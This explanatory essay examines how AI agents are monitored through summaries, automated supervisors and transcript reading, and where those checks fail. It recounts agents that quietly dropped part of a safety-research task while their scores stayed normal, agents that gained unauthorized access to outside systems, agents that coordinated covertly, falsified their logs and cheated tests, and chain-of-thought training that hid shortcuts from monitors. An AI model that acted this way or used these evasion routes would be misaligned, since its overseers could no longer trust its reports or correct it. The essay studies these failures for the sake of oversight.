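Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked the summaries by comparing a varied sample of them with the original interactions, some from real customers and some from staff deliberately trying to misuse Claude. They rated whether each summary was accurate, with nothing made up, and complete, with nothing important left out. They could answer "Yes," "Mostly," "Partially" or "No," and "Yes" or "Mostly" counted as good enough. By that standard, 96 percent of the summaries were accurate enough for judging harm and 98 percent were complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the summaries, is now very old, and current models would probably do better.

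These are good results for such heavy compression, but out of a million summaries, 20,000 (2 percent) would still not be complete enough and 40,000 (4 percent) would not be accurate enough. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 40,000 and 60,000 summaries would have at least one of these faults.

If the faults were random, they would hardly matter for catching people who misuse Claude repeatedly. If a user has five harmful interactions and each summary has a 2 percent chance of leaving out something important, the chance that all five do is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a billion. But if the model fails to recognize what the user is doing, it will probably fail all five times.

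An average does not show whether that is happening. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one interaction in 1,000 is of a kind the model has never met. It writes an inadequate summary of every one of these, and of 2 percent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percent. The raters would still report that about 98 percent of summaries were good enough, even though the model had failed on every unusual interaction. If they checked 500 summaries at random, they would more likely than not see no unusual ones at all.

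It isn't clear whether unusual cases fare worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models summarizing research tend to drop qualifications, and a model summarizing a log might leave out an odd detail in the same way. But odd details can also stand out, and this model had instructions to look for problems. Including deliberate misuse in the sample was sensible, but staff can imitate only the kinds of misuse they have thought of.

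People also find it hard to rate a summary's completeness, because they have to decide what was important. If a summary of the captain's fire had left out the quiet, most readers who compared it with a recording would probably still have called it complete.

### Checking only what already looks suspicious

Outside the validation exercise, reviewers opened the original interactions only after a summary had raised concern. They could therefore catch false alarms, but they were much less likely to discover that a reassuring summary was wrong, because they had no reason to check the interactions it described.

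Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the model's harm grades. Precision is the share of users graded as harmful who really were, and recall is the share of harmful users whom the model graded as harmful. The team compared the grades with the judgments of reviewers, who had started from the summaries. If a summary described a harm and the model graded it too low, a reviewer could correct the grade. But if the summary never mentioned the harm, the reviewer would probably agree that the user was harmless, and the miss would not lower the measured recall.

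The team concluded that Anthropic's existing safeguards were largely working. Claude regularly refused improper requests, and the worst real misuse they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They may well be right, but their conclusion rests partly on the same summaries. A company may never hear about the misuse it fails to detect, whereas the researchers in the Swedish screening trial could count the cancers that doctors diagnosed later.

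Reviewers could open some records at random even when the summaries looked fine. That would mean reading the private work of people who had given no reason for suspicion, and Sumers and colleagues cite privacy as one reason not to have people read unflagged traffic.

### Monitoring the company's own agents

By 2026 Anthropic was using summaries to watch its own agents as well as its customers. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors this internal work.

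Claude models read samples of the agents' activity after the fact and flag signs of trouble, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or weakening security. A second stage removes common false alarms and uses hierarchical summarization to pick out the most worrying actions. Finally, researchers manually review about 50 transcripts a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

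Without the second stage, human reviewers could not keep up. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. For every 50 false alarms that now reach a person, more than 9,000 would do so without it. In two cases, though, it also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had caught.

Those losses are probably tolerable if they are random, thezvi argues, because enough real problems still get through for people to notice them. But if the losses follow a pattern, people might never see some kinds of misbehavior. The same uncertainty applies to the 2 percent of summaries that were not complete enough.

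The post also suggests that monitors should flag anything they can't make sense of, even if nothing seems wrong. The fire captain acted on much the same basis when he ordered his crew out without knowing what was going on. This rule might catch trouble that fits no existing category, but it would probably also produce many more false alarms, and people who read 50 transcripts a week have little time to check them.

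### The notebook that nobody read for three days

The *Risk Report* also describes failures in Anthropic's own safety work. In one, a group of agents stopped doing part of their task, but their scores still looked normal. A commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recounts this failure in detail.

Researchers asked several Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but causes a model trained on it to misbehave. Such research can help developers recognize this kind of data. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work mainly through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

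One agent became concerned that it was, in effect, designing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone who thought progress was slower than expected opened the notebook and found the reason.

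Understanding the notebook took no special skill, because the agent had written down its decision. Unlike the trainee nurse, who looked at the evidence without knowing what it meant, these researchers would probably have understood the notebook immediately, but for three days they had no reason to look at it.

The scores presumably measured how well each dataset worked, and an agent can improve a dataset by refining an old technique. The search for new techniques had stopped, but a program that scores finished datasets does not account for datasets that were never made. Each dataset could also have looked good to a researcher who opened it.

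The person opened the notebook because something expected had not happened, which is also how the commander at the plastics factory realized he had misread the fire. So people can detect a problem through scores and summaries if they have a good idea of how the work should be going. But slow progress is a weak cue, since research is often slow for ordinary reasons. The delay may be closer to Cowan's account, in which discrepancies slowly add up, than to the instructor's glance into the incubator.

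A summary that covered the notebook might have revealed the problem sooner, because a model summarizing those pages could easily have reported that the agents had given up part of the task. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against relying on scores and finished work than against summaries in general.

Anthropic did not consider the episode a breach of its defenses. It was troubled that agents had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing right away, and that the decision had spread from one agent to others. In thezvi's view, this was mainly a failure of process. The researchers had asked for something easily misused, some reluctance was understandable, and an agent that won't do part of a task should be free to tell the people in charge. This seems right for these agents. An instruction to report any part of the task they had dropped might have revealed the problem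 on the first day. It would help much less with an agent that wanted to conceal what it was doing.

### Whether people would notice a slowdown

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the *Risk Report*, points out that sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately puts in less effort than it could, is inherently hard to detect. Anthropic argues that a moderate slowdown in its safety research would not be catastrophic, that people would notice a severe one from the project's overall progress, and that its researchers are still closely involved and skeptical of what the models produce.

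The notebook episode gives this argument some support, since someone did notice that the project was slow. But noticing that requires knowing how long the work should take. Researchers who have done similar work have some sense of this, which may become harder to keep as agents take over more of the work and its normal pace keeps changing. Anthropic also knows about this case only because somebody noticed it, so the case can't show how often agents have dropped part of a task without anyone finding out.

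People also depend on agents to write down their reasons, and some of Anthropic's training may have made those reasons less informative. By mistake, the process that graded Claude's work sometimes had access to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or while it acts. This affected 5.1 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and smaller shares for other models. A model graded on its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that scores well. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Mythos Preview was later better than other models at hiding misconduct from monitors that could read its reasoning. Anthropic did not see evidence that the model's written reasoning had become less faithful in other respects.

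### Missing flags and missing records

A monitor may raise no alarm because it is not running. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to block dangerous requests about biology did not work on conversations between Claude and about 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on Claude. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifier would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no flags from roughly 133 million exchanges, and could not tell from the lack of flags alone that anything was wrong.

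Anthropic had kept conversations from this period, so it could search them afterward with a newer model. People then read the 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate tests and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

A search can also fail because it leaves out the relevant records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents the review found, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

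The review covered about 141,000 transcripts. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI-run search, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the set contained a fourth incident, from January. That incident was not in the first 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it.

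Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents again was a useful check on the method, but all four came from tests built by the same partner, so it is less clear how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

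The January incident had gone undiscovered for about seven months. thezvi sees the late discovery of the first three incidents as a reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehavior by its models. The transcripts had been available all along, but Anthropic changed its stance and began a search only when another company's disclosure prompted it to.

Outside reviewers of the *Risk Report* have had less information than Anthropic's staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The company has since announced terms that would give independent evaluators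 more access.

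## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack through AI analysts

The attack on Hugging Face that prompted Anthropic's search left far more records than a few people could read. In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators reconstructed the attack by having AI agents do most of the reading, and they were unusually open about what went wrong.

### The attack and an early warning

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to leave each other messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging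 Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. They broke into its production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents that were using an internal server as an improvised message board, and advised that the test could continue. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the message board. As in some of the incidents Klein's team studied, people had noticed the early signs, but the information did not reach those who needed it.

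### More than anyone could read

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

A rough calculation, with assumed figures, gives an idea of the problem. Suppose the average transcript has 2 million tokens, a token is about three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute. Reading everything would then take

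1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 7,800,000 minutes,

or 130,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 65 years of work. Three people reading 12 hours a day for six days would get through about two transcripts. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle take in all 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. In each search, the model read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, consulted some of the transcripts,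 and wrote a report. The investigators read reports and looked up some of the passages they were based on.

This is hierarchical summarization again, but the analysis agents had much more freedom than the model that summarized Anthropic's customer records. They often managed agents of their own and worked out many details of the methods themselves. They wrote well over 1,000 pages. Reading 1,000 pages of 500 words each would take one person about 33 hours. The investigators never had time to go through much of what some searches produced, including one on how the agents organized their teams.

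### Mistakes that took time to find

Wijk and colleagues worried that these analysts might have made errors that nobody caught, that the analysts' sympathies might have influenced the investigators' impressions, and that the analysts might have been deceptive.

The first worry came from mistakes the analysis agents had already made. While preparing an early chart, one agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A chart made from partial data looks as finished as a complete one, so nothing on the page would have prompted them to check. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

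The searches also missed things they were meant to find. An early search for deception did not reveal that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The investigators learned of this only on their third visit and then designed a search for it. That search found 96 such transcripts but still missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board. Estimates of how many agents had shown interest in tampering ranged from 20 to about 50 percent, depending on how strictly the model applied the definition. A reader who saw only one of those figures would not know how much it depended on the wording of a question.

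Some misreadings had causes other than careless reading by an AI. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE," which kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage of some joint project. It was an agent's name, and the agent it usually referred to handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Someone who took the name for a stage could read an accurate summary of the messages and still not see that one agent was directing so much of the work. The investigators corrected the mistake once they had enough transcripts to trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

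They also asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, without saying what. Many of its claims turned out to be wrong, and checking them took time that the investigators were already short of, but it did find some real conflicts between agents. As with the explosives in Anthropic's customer records, an AI analyst could report something that nobody had specifically asked about.

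### An analyst that took the agent's side

The error that seems hardest to guard against concerned an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem. It pointed out that other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, for all the attacking agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

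The investigators did not see either analyst plainly lie. But an analyst's account can get each event right and still give the reader the wrong idea of what happened. Such an account might well pass the kind of check for accuracy and completeness that Anthropic's staff carried out.

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worried that this made the agents' reasoning and deception look better than they were. They also suspected that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents had been, which would make the attack look more alarming. These two biases do not cancel out, because one concerns the agents' motives and the other their abilities.

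The sympathy has at least two possible explanations. One is that a transcript includes the agent's own reasoning, and an agent doing something wrong often writes out a justification. An analyst, human or AI, who reads only that side for long enough may start to accept it. The other is that the analyst and the agents it studied had learned similar habits of judgment. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

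The reason determines how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst excuses one malicious act in ten. If a second analyst errs equally often but independently, both will excuse the same act only one time in a hundred. If they share a blind spot, both will excuse it ten times in a hundred, and their agreement will make the investigator more confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that thin but consistent evidence tends to produce this kind of overconfidence.

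It is reasonable to suspect that shared training caused the problem, but nobody has shown that it did. To find out, someone would have to give the same transcripts to people and to models from several developers, then compare their accounts. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Hugging Face had chosen another developer's model for its own investigation for practical reasons rather than for independence. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and had analysis agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

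That log recorded the attackers' actions but not their reasoning, so it contained no excuses that an analyst might accept. It also gave much less evidence of their motives. The METR and Redwood investigators could establish that the agents were after information about the scoring only because they had the agents' chains of thought. Hugging Face did not publish an error rate for its AI analysts, so its experience does not show that a model from another developer judges more accurately.

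### Whether the analyst could be trusted

The third worry was that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied or deliberately misled the investigators. Copies of the model had knowingly taken part in out-of-bounds activity, and Wijk and colleagues thought that reading about agents colluding might make an analyst more inclined to collude. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

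One of the investigation's more reassuring findings was that the agents seemed only rarely to think about hiding anything from people, though they often reasoned about getting around automated security checks. This finding rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's searches, and a dishonest analyst that concealed a lot could submit the same report as an honest one that found little. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which gives the finding some support, but they were not independent of the company whose models were under investigation.

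Critics objected to using a model involved in the incident to investigate it. One version of the objection is that this may be acceptable with present models but would fail completely if agents really were scheming together, which is when an investigation would matter most.

This argument is hard to answer for future investigations, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the findings of this one. The message counts do not depend on the analyst's sympathies, and the investigators themselves read many of the messages, as well as selected parts of many transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported plenty that reflected badly on the agents. For example, when it searched for attempts to warn people, it found at most six agents that had considered doing so and none that had done it. This is not what one would expect from a model trying to protect the agents. It could still have left out the worst cases,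 and reading the ones it included could not rule that out.

### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators checked the analysts' claims against the transcripts as much as they could, but the material was hard to understand in small pieces. For example, the first message on the main message board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA." The agent that wrote it had concluded that its task was impossible, because no other part of the program used the output of the faulty code, and it was asking for ideas. Other agents seemed to understand messages like this immediately, perhaps because they were copies of similar models working on similar tasks. A person needed a lot of context, which, under the assumptions above, could mean a transcript that takes 100 hours to read.

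The analysts' reports were also often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings, which made it difficult to know which claims to check. Even a perfect match between a claim and a transcript was not quite conclusive, because about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it would also have been harder to find.

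Their most effective check compared messages with transcripts. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they took 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

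Every message must have an author, so if most messages come from authors who don't appear in the collected transcripts, most of the relevant transcripts are missing. The investigator can see this without knowing what the missing transcripts contain, whereas even a careful reading of the collected ones would not have revealed the gap.

OpenAI then provided a much fuller set of transcripts. When the investigators repeated the test on 100 new messages, they could link all but one to an agent in the transcripts. An AI agent again did the searching, but this task left less room for sympathy or judgment than deciding whether an act was deceptive. The fuller set changed the investigators' understanding a good deal. During this visit, they discovered the falsified entries and learned that PHASEONE was an agent.

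### The case for using AI analysts anyway

Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. But they judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the days available, and the reading-time calculation supports this. They got somewhat better results by changing their instructions to the analysts as they went along.

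The AI analysts' account was flawed, but without them there would have been hardly any independent account at all. The three investigators could have read samples themselves, spending ten minutes on each of the 1,300 transcripts in the time it would take to read two in full. That would have given them a first-hand impression of the agents' behavior, free of any analyst's bias. But they would have read only about 0.2 percent of each transcript and probably not understood much of it, let alone reconstructed projects involving hundreds of agents.

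Some of the gaps in the investigation had nothing to do with AI analysts. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI kept their investigation so narrow, and why about 10 percent of the activity logs were lost. The investigation was originally planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information.

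OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they weighed the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. In late August, two people with no access to OpenAI's records found one of the earlier boards. The Next Web reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the open web, without a tip, for signs of unauthorized agent behavior. They found a German-language programming site where OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits,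 trading ways to cheat on their tasks.

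## Whether reading AI records can become an expert skill

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack often understood little of a single message without a lot of context. Someone who read such records every day might eventually recognize trouble at a glance, as some nurses could with newborns. Kahneman and Klein argue that such intuition can be trusted only when cues reliably go with particular outcomes and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Whether reading AI records can meet either condition depends partly on what the records contain.

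### The layers of an AI's record

An agent's work leaves evidence at several depths, and the deepest is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. They determine what the agent does, but people can't read them directly. Researchers instead use probes, small programs trained to find a particular pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and can catch deception that a model never puts into words. A supervisor who uses a probe still sees only a score, and somebody had to choose what the probe would look for.

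The chain of thought, or written reasoning, is the level above the activations. The agent's actions and the outputs of its tools are the next level up. Computers log these actions and outputs as they happen, so the logs are usually the best evidence of what an agent did, although some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified a few entries. The logs are weaker evidence of why an agent did something. A log may show that an agent opened a file of test answers, but not whether it went looking for them.

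The top layer is the agent's own report, which it writes for a reader after the work is done. The report has the weaknesses of any summary, and the agent may also have something to hide. The two middle layers, the reasoning and the actions, make up the raw record that people can read.

### Why written reasoning is partly testimony

The chain of thought is the most tempting layer for a human reader because it is in ordinary language and seems to explain the agent's motives, which it does to some extent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that their design made long chains of step-by-step reasoning impossible without it. A model that has to write down a plan to carry it out can't easily keep the plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that a monitor with access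 to the chain of thought caught cheating on coding tasks much better than one that saw only actions and outputs.

But the chain of thought is also a model's own account of what it is doing, and training can change that account without improving the model's behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.

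Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs kept pace with the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. The mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80, so anyone who read only the reasoning would probably have concluded that the model was behaving better.

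In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, Google found that the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google released neither model, and the size of the effect elsewhere can't be estimated from a single small run. Even at the end of the penalized run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but an innocent-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence that nothing is.

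### Whether the cues last

A baby with sepsis looks much the same today as in the 1980s, so what a nurse learns about sick babies stays true for a whole career. AI companies release new models every few months, so even if a reader learns how one model writes when it is about to cheat, the next may write differently or not mention cheating at all.

Such changes can also go unnoticed. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not exist yet. Where models do their reasoning may also change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth," a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, people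 will have less of it to read.

An improvement can be hard to interpret as well. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model cheated fairly openly. METR took this as reassuring, because a company that could detect and report this behavior would probably also notice something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A baby who looks better usually is better, but a transcript that looks better could mean either thing. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

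Some cues should last longer because they come from the work and not from a model's writing style. For example, if an agent's report contradicts its log, something is wrong whichever company built the agent. The difficulty of the task may be another lasting cue. METR's review of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. A reader who knows this can check the hardest tasks most closely, much as good forecasters come to work looking for the problem of the day. So AI records probably meet the first condition in part, for readers who learn how the work should go rather than how a particular model writes.

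### Whether readers find out if they were right

The second condition is harder to meet. A nurse who suspects an infection usually learns within days whether the baby had one. She also sees what happens to the babies she was not worried about, so she can learn from her misses as well as her false alarms.

Someone who reads transcripts gets feedback on their judgments about some faults. If the reader thinks an agent's program is broken, running it may settle the matter. But if the reader thinks the agent meant to mislead someone, later events may never show whether the reader was right. And when a reader wrongly passes a transcript as harmless, often nobody looks at it again.

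Experiments can help check a reader's guess about why a model acted as it did. *why do models task game* describes "model forensics," in which researchers test a suspected motive by changing what a model believes and observing whether it acts differently. They found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether it would get credit for partial success. A simple bad habit would not depend on these beliefs. The finding would give some confirmation to a reader who had guessed that the model was taking advantage of weak oversight, but only about the model's general tendencies, not about the particular run that had looked suspicious.

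Readers could also practice on staged cases. Researchers have built collections of runs in which they told certain agents to commit sabotage, so they know which ones did. A person could read hundreds of these and get the answer after each one, much as a trainee radiologist can study old mammograms from women whose outcomes are known. But staged sabotage may not look like real sabotage, so a reader trained only on staged cases might become expert mainly in those. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and OpenAI notes that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

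### How well people read transcripts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested people on one of these collections, SHADE-Arena, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job, such as booking travel, and may also secretly do something harmful, such as always choosing a needlessly expensive airline. The researchers removed the agents' written reasoning because it made the task too easy for both people and AI. Several participants, recruited online, judged whether the agent's behavior in each transcript was suspicious.

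The participants' majority answer was right for 42 percent of the transcripts, and GPT-5-mini, a small, now old model, was right for 58 percent. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the collection contained sabotage, so calling every one suspicious would have been more accurate than either. To score 42 percent, the participants must have missed most of the sabotage or flagged most of the innocent runs.

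This is a poor result, but the test was hard for human readers. The participants were not experts, and they spent about three minutes on each question. The scoring may also have counted some good judgments as mistakes, because a run counted as innocent if the agent did not complete the sabotage, even if it had tried. People did much better on conversations in which an AI tutor might be manipulating a student, for example into clicking a suspicious link. The majority was right on 83 percent of these, and GPT-5-mini on 82 percent. Most adults have had years of practice at noticing when someone in a conversation wants something from them, but very little practice at auditing a log of bookings.

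However, practice with conversation is of limited help. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), players question AI agents and try to identify the deceptive one. They succeeded in 56.6 percent of 415 sessions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Players who used all eight of their questions did no better than average.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's chain of thought affect later ones. They took a model's reasoning about a simple arithmetic problem, deleted one sentence, and had the model continue from there to see whether a later sentence changed. Then they showed 80 university graduates the original text and asked which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. The graduates chose correctly 29 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance.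 Those already familiar with such reasoning did no better than the rest. Accuracy was 38 percent for text from DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent for text from Qwen-3, so a reader who had some success with one model could do worse than chance with another.

The study gives good reason to distrust any confident story about why a model reached its answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can notice trouble. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A supervisor could easily miss the importance of that sentence and still notice an agent writing that it planned to cheat. Familiarity with AI reasoning also differs from practice with feedback, so the study does not show that such practice would fail.

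METR's staff are closer to being experienced readers, since checking agents' runs for cheating is part of their work. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose one task's secret tests, and in another task had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Detecting the cheating mattered for METR's estimate of the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

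These are examples of what METR found, which is not quite the same as what first made someone suspicious. Crandall's interviews with nurses were useful because she asked what first made them suspicious, and her method would work equally well with transcript readers. It could show whether they use cues, comparable to "sick eyes," that nobody has written down.

### The case for automated supervisors

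People who would leave monitoring to machines can argue that it doesn't matter whether humans can become expert at reading AI records. Even an expert could not have read all the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, as AI models did. A machine can also check every action before it happens, without the boredom that human reviewers feel after many requests. METR's review found that the monitoring systems AI companies use had caught many instances of harmful behavior, though the systems varied in quality.

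*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well such supervisors work on AI agents doing office tasks for a simulated online store, such as working out refunds for late deliveries. It used 62 runs in which the agent was heading for failure and 25 in which it was heading for success. Five AI supervisors watched each run step by step without knowing how it would end. Before every action that could not be undone, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it go ahead or, only once per run, replace it with a different action.

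The researchers then restored the simulated store to its exact state before that action and let the agent carry on from the replacement five times. They also let it carry on five times from its original action, because an agent sometimes recovers without help. The benefit of the intervention is

share of successes after the replacement − share of successes after the original action.

| Supervisor | Intervened in runs heading for failure | Benefit in those runs | Intervened in runs heading for success |
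|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every bad run and left most of the good ones alone, and the best of them rescued almost half of the failures with a single action. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so this kind of supervision doesn't have to be expensive. Because most of the good runs came from a stronger agent than the bad ones did, Canale and Soulis checked whether the supervisors were just recognizing the agent. A supervisor doing that would have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' good runs, but these supervisors raised fewer.

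False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most runs succeed. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are heading for failure. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would intervene in 9 or 10 of those and in about 80 of the other 990. The test included only 25 good runs, so the model's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. In the simulated store, unnecessary interventions did almost no harm because the agent usually finished the job anyway. If each intervention required a person's attention, that person would spend most of the time on runs with nothing wrong.

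Adding a person can also make a good system worse. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used advice from an AI model to judge whether something was deceptive. The model alone scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing, and the people it advised scored 0.76.

### What a monitor's score describes

The main reply is that a monitor's score describes only the failures its test contains. Canale and Soulis give an example from older tests, in which a model has to identify the step where a failed run went wrong. A program that always named the last step, without reading anything, would be right 67 to 96 percent of the time. They designed their own test to prevent this, and forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step reduced its benefit by 17 points.

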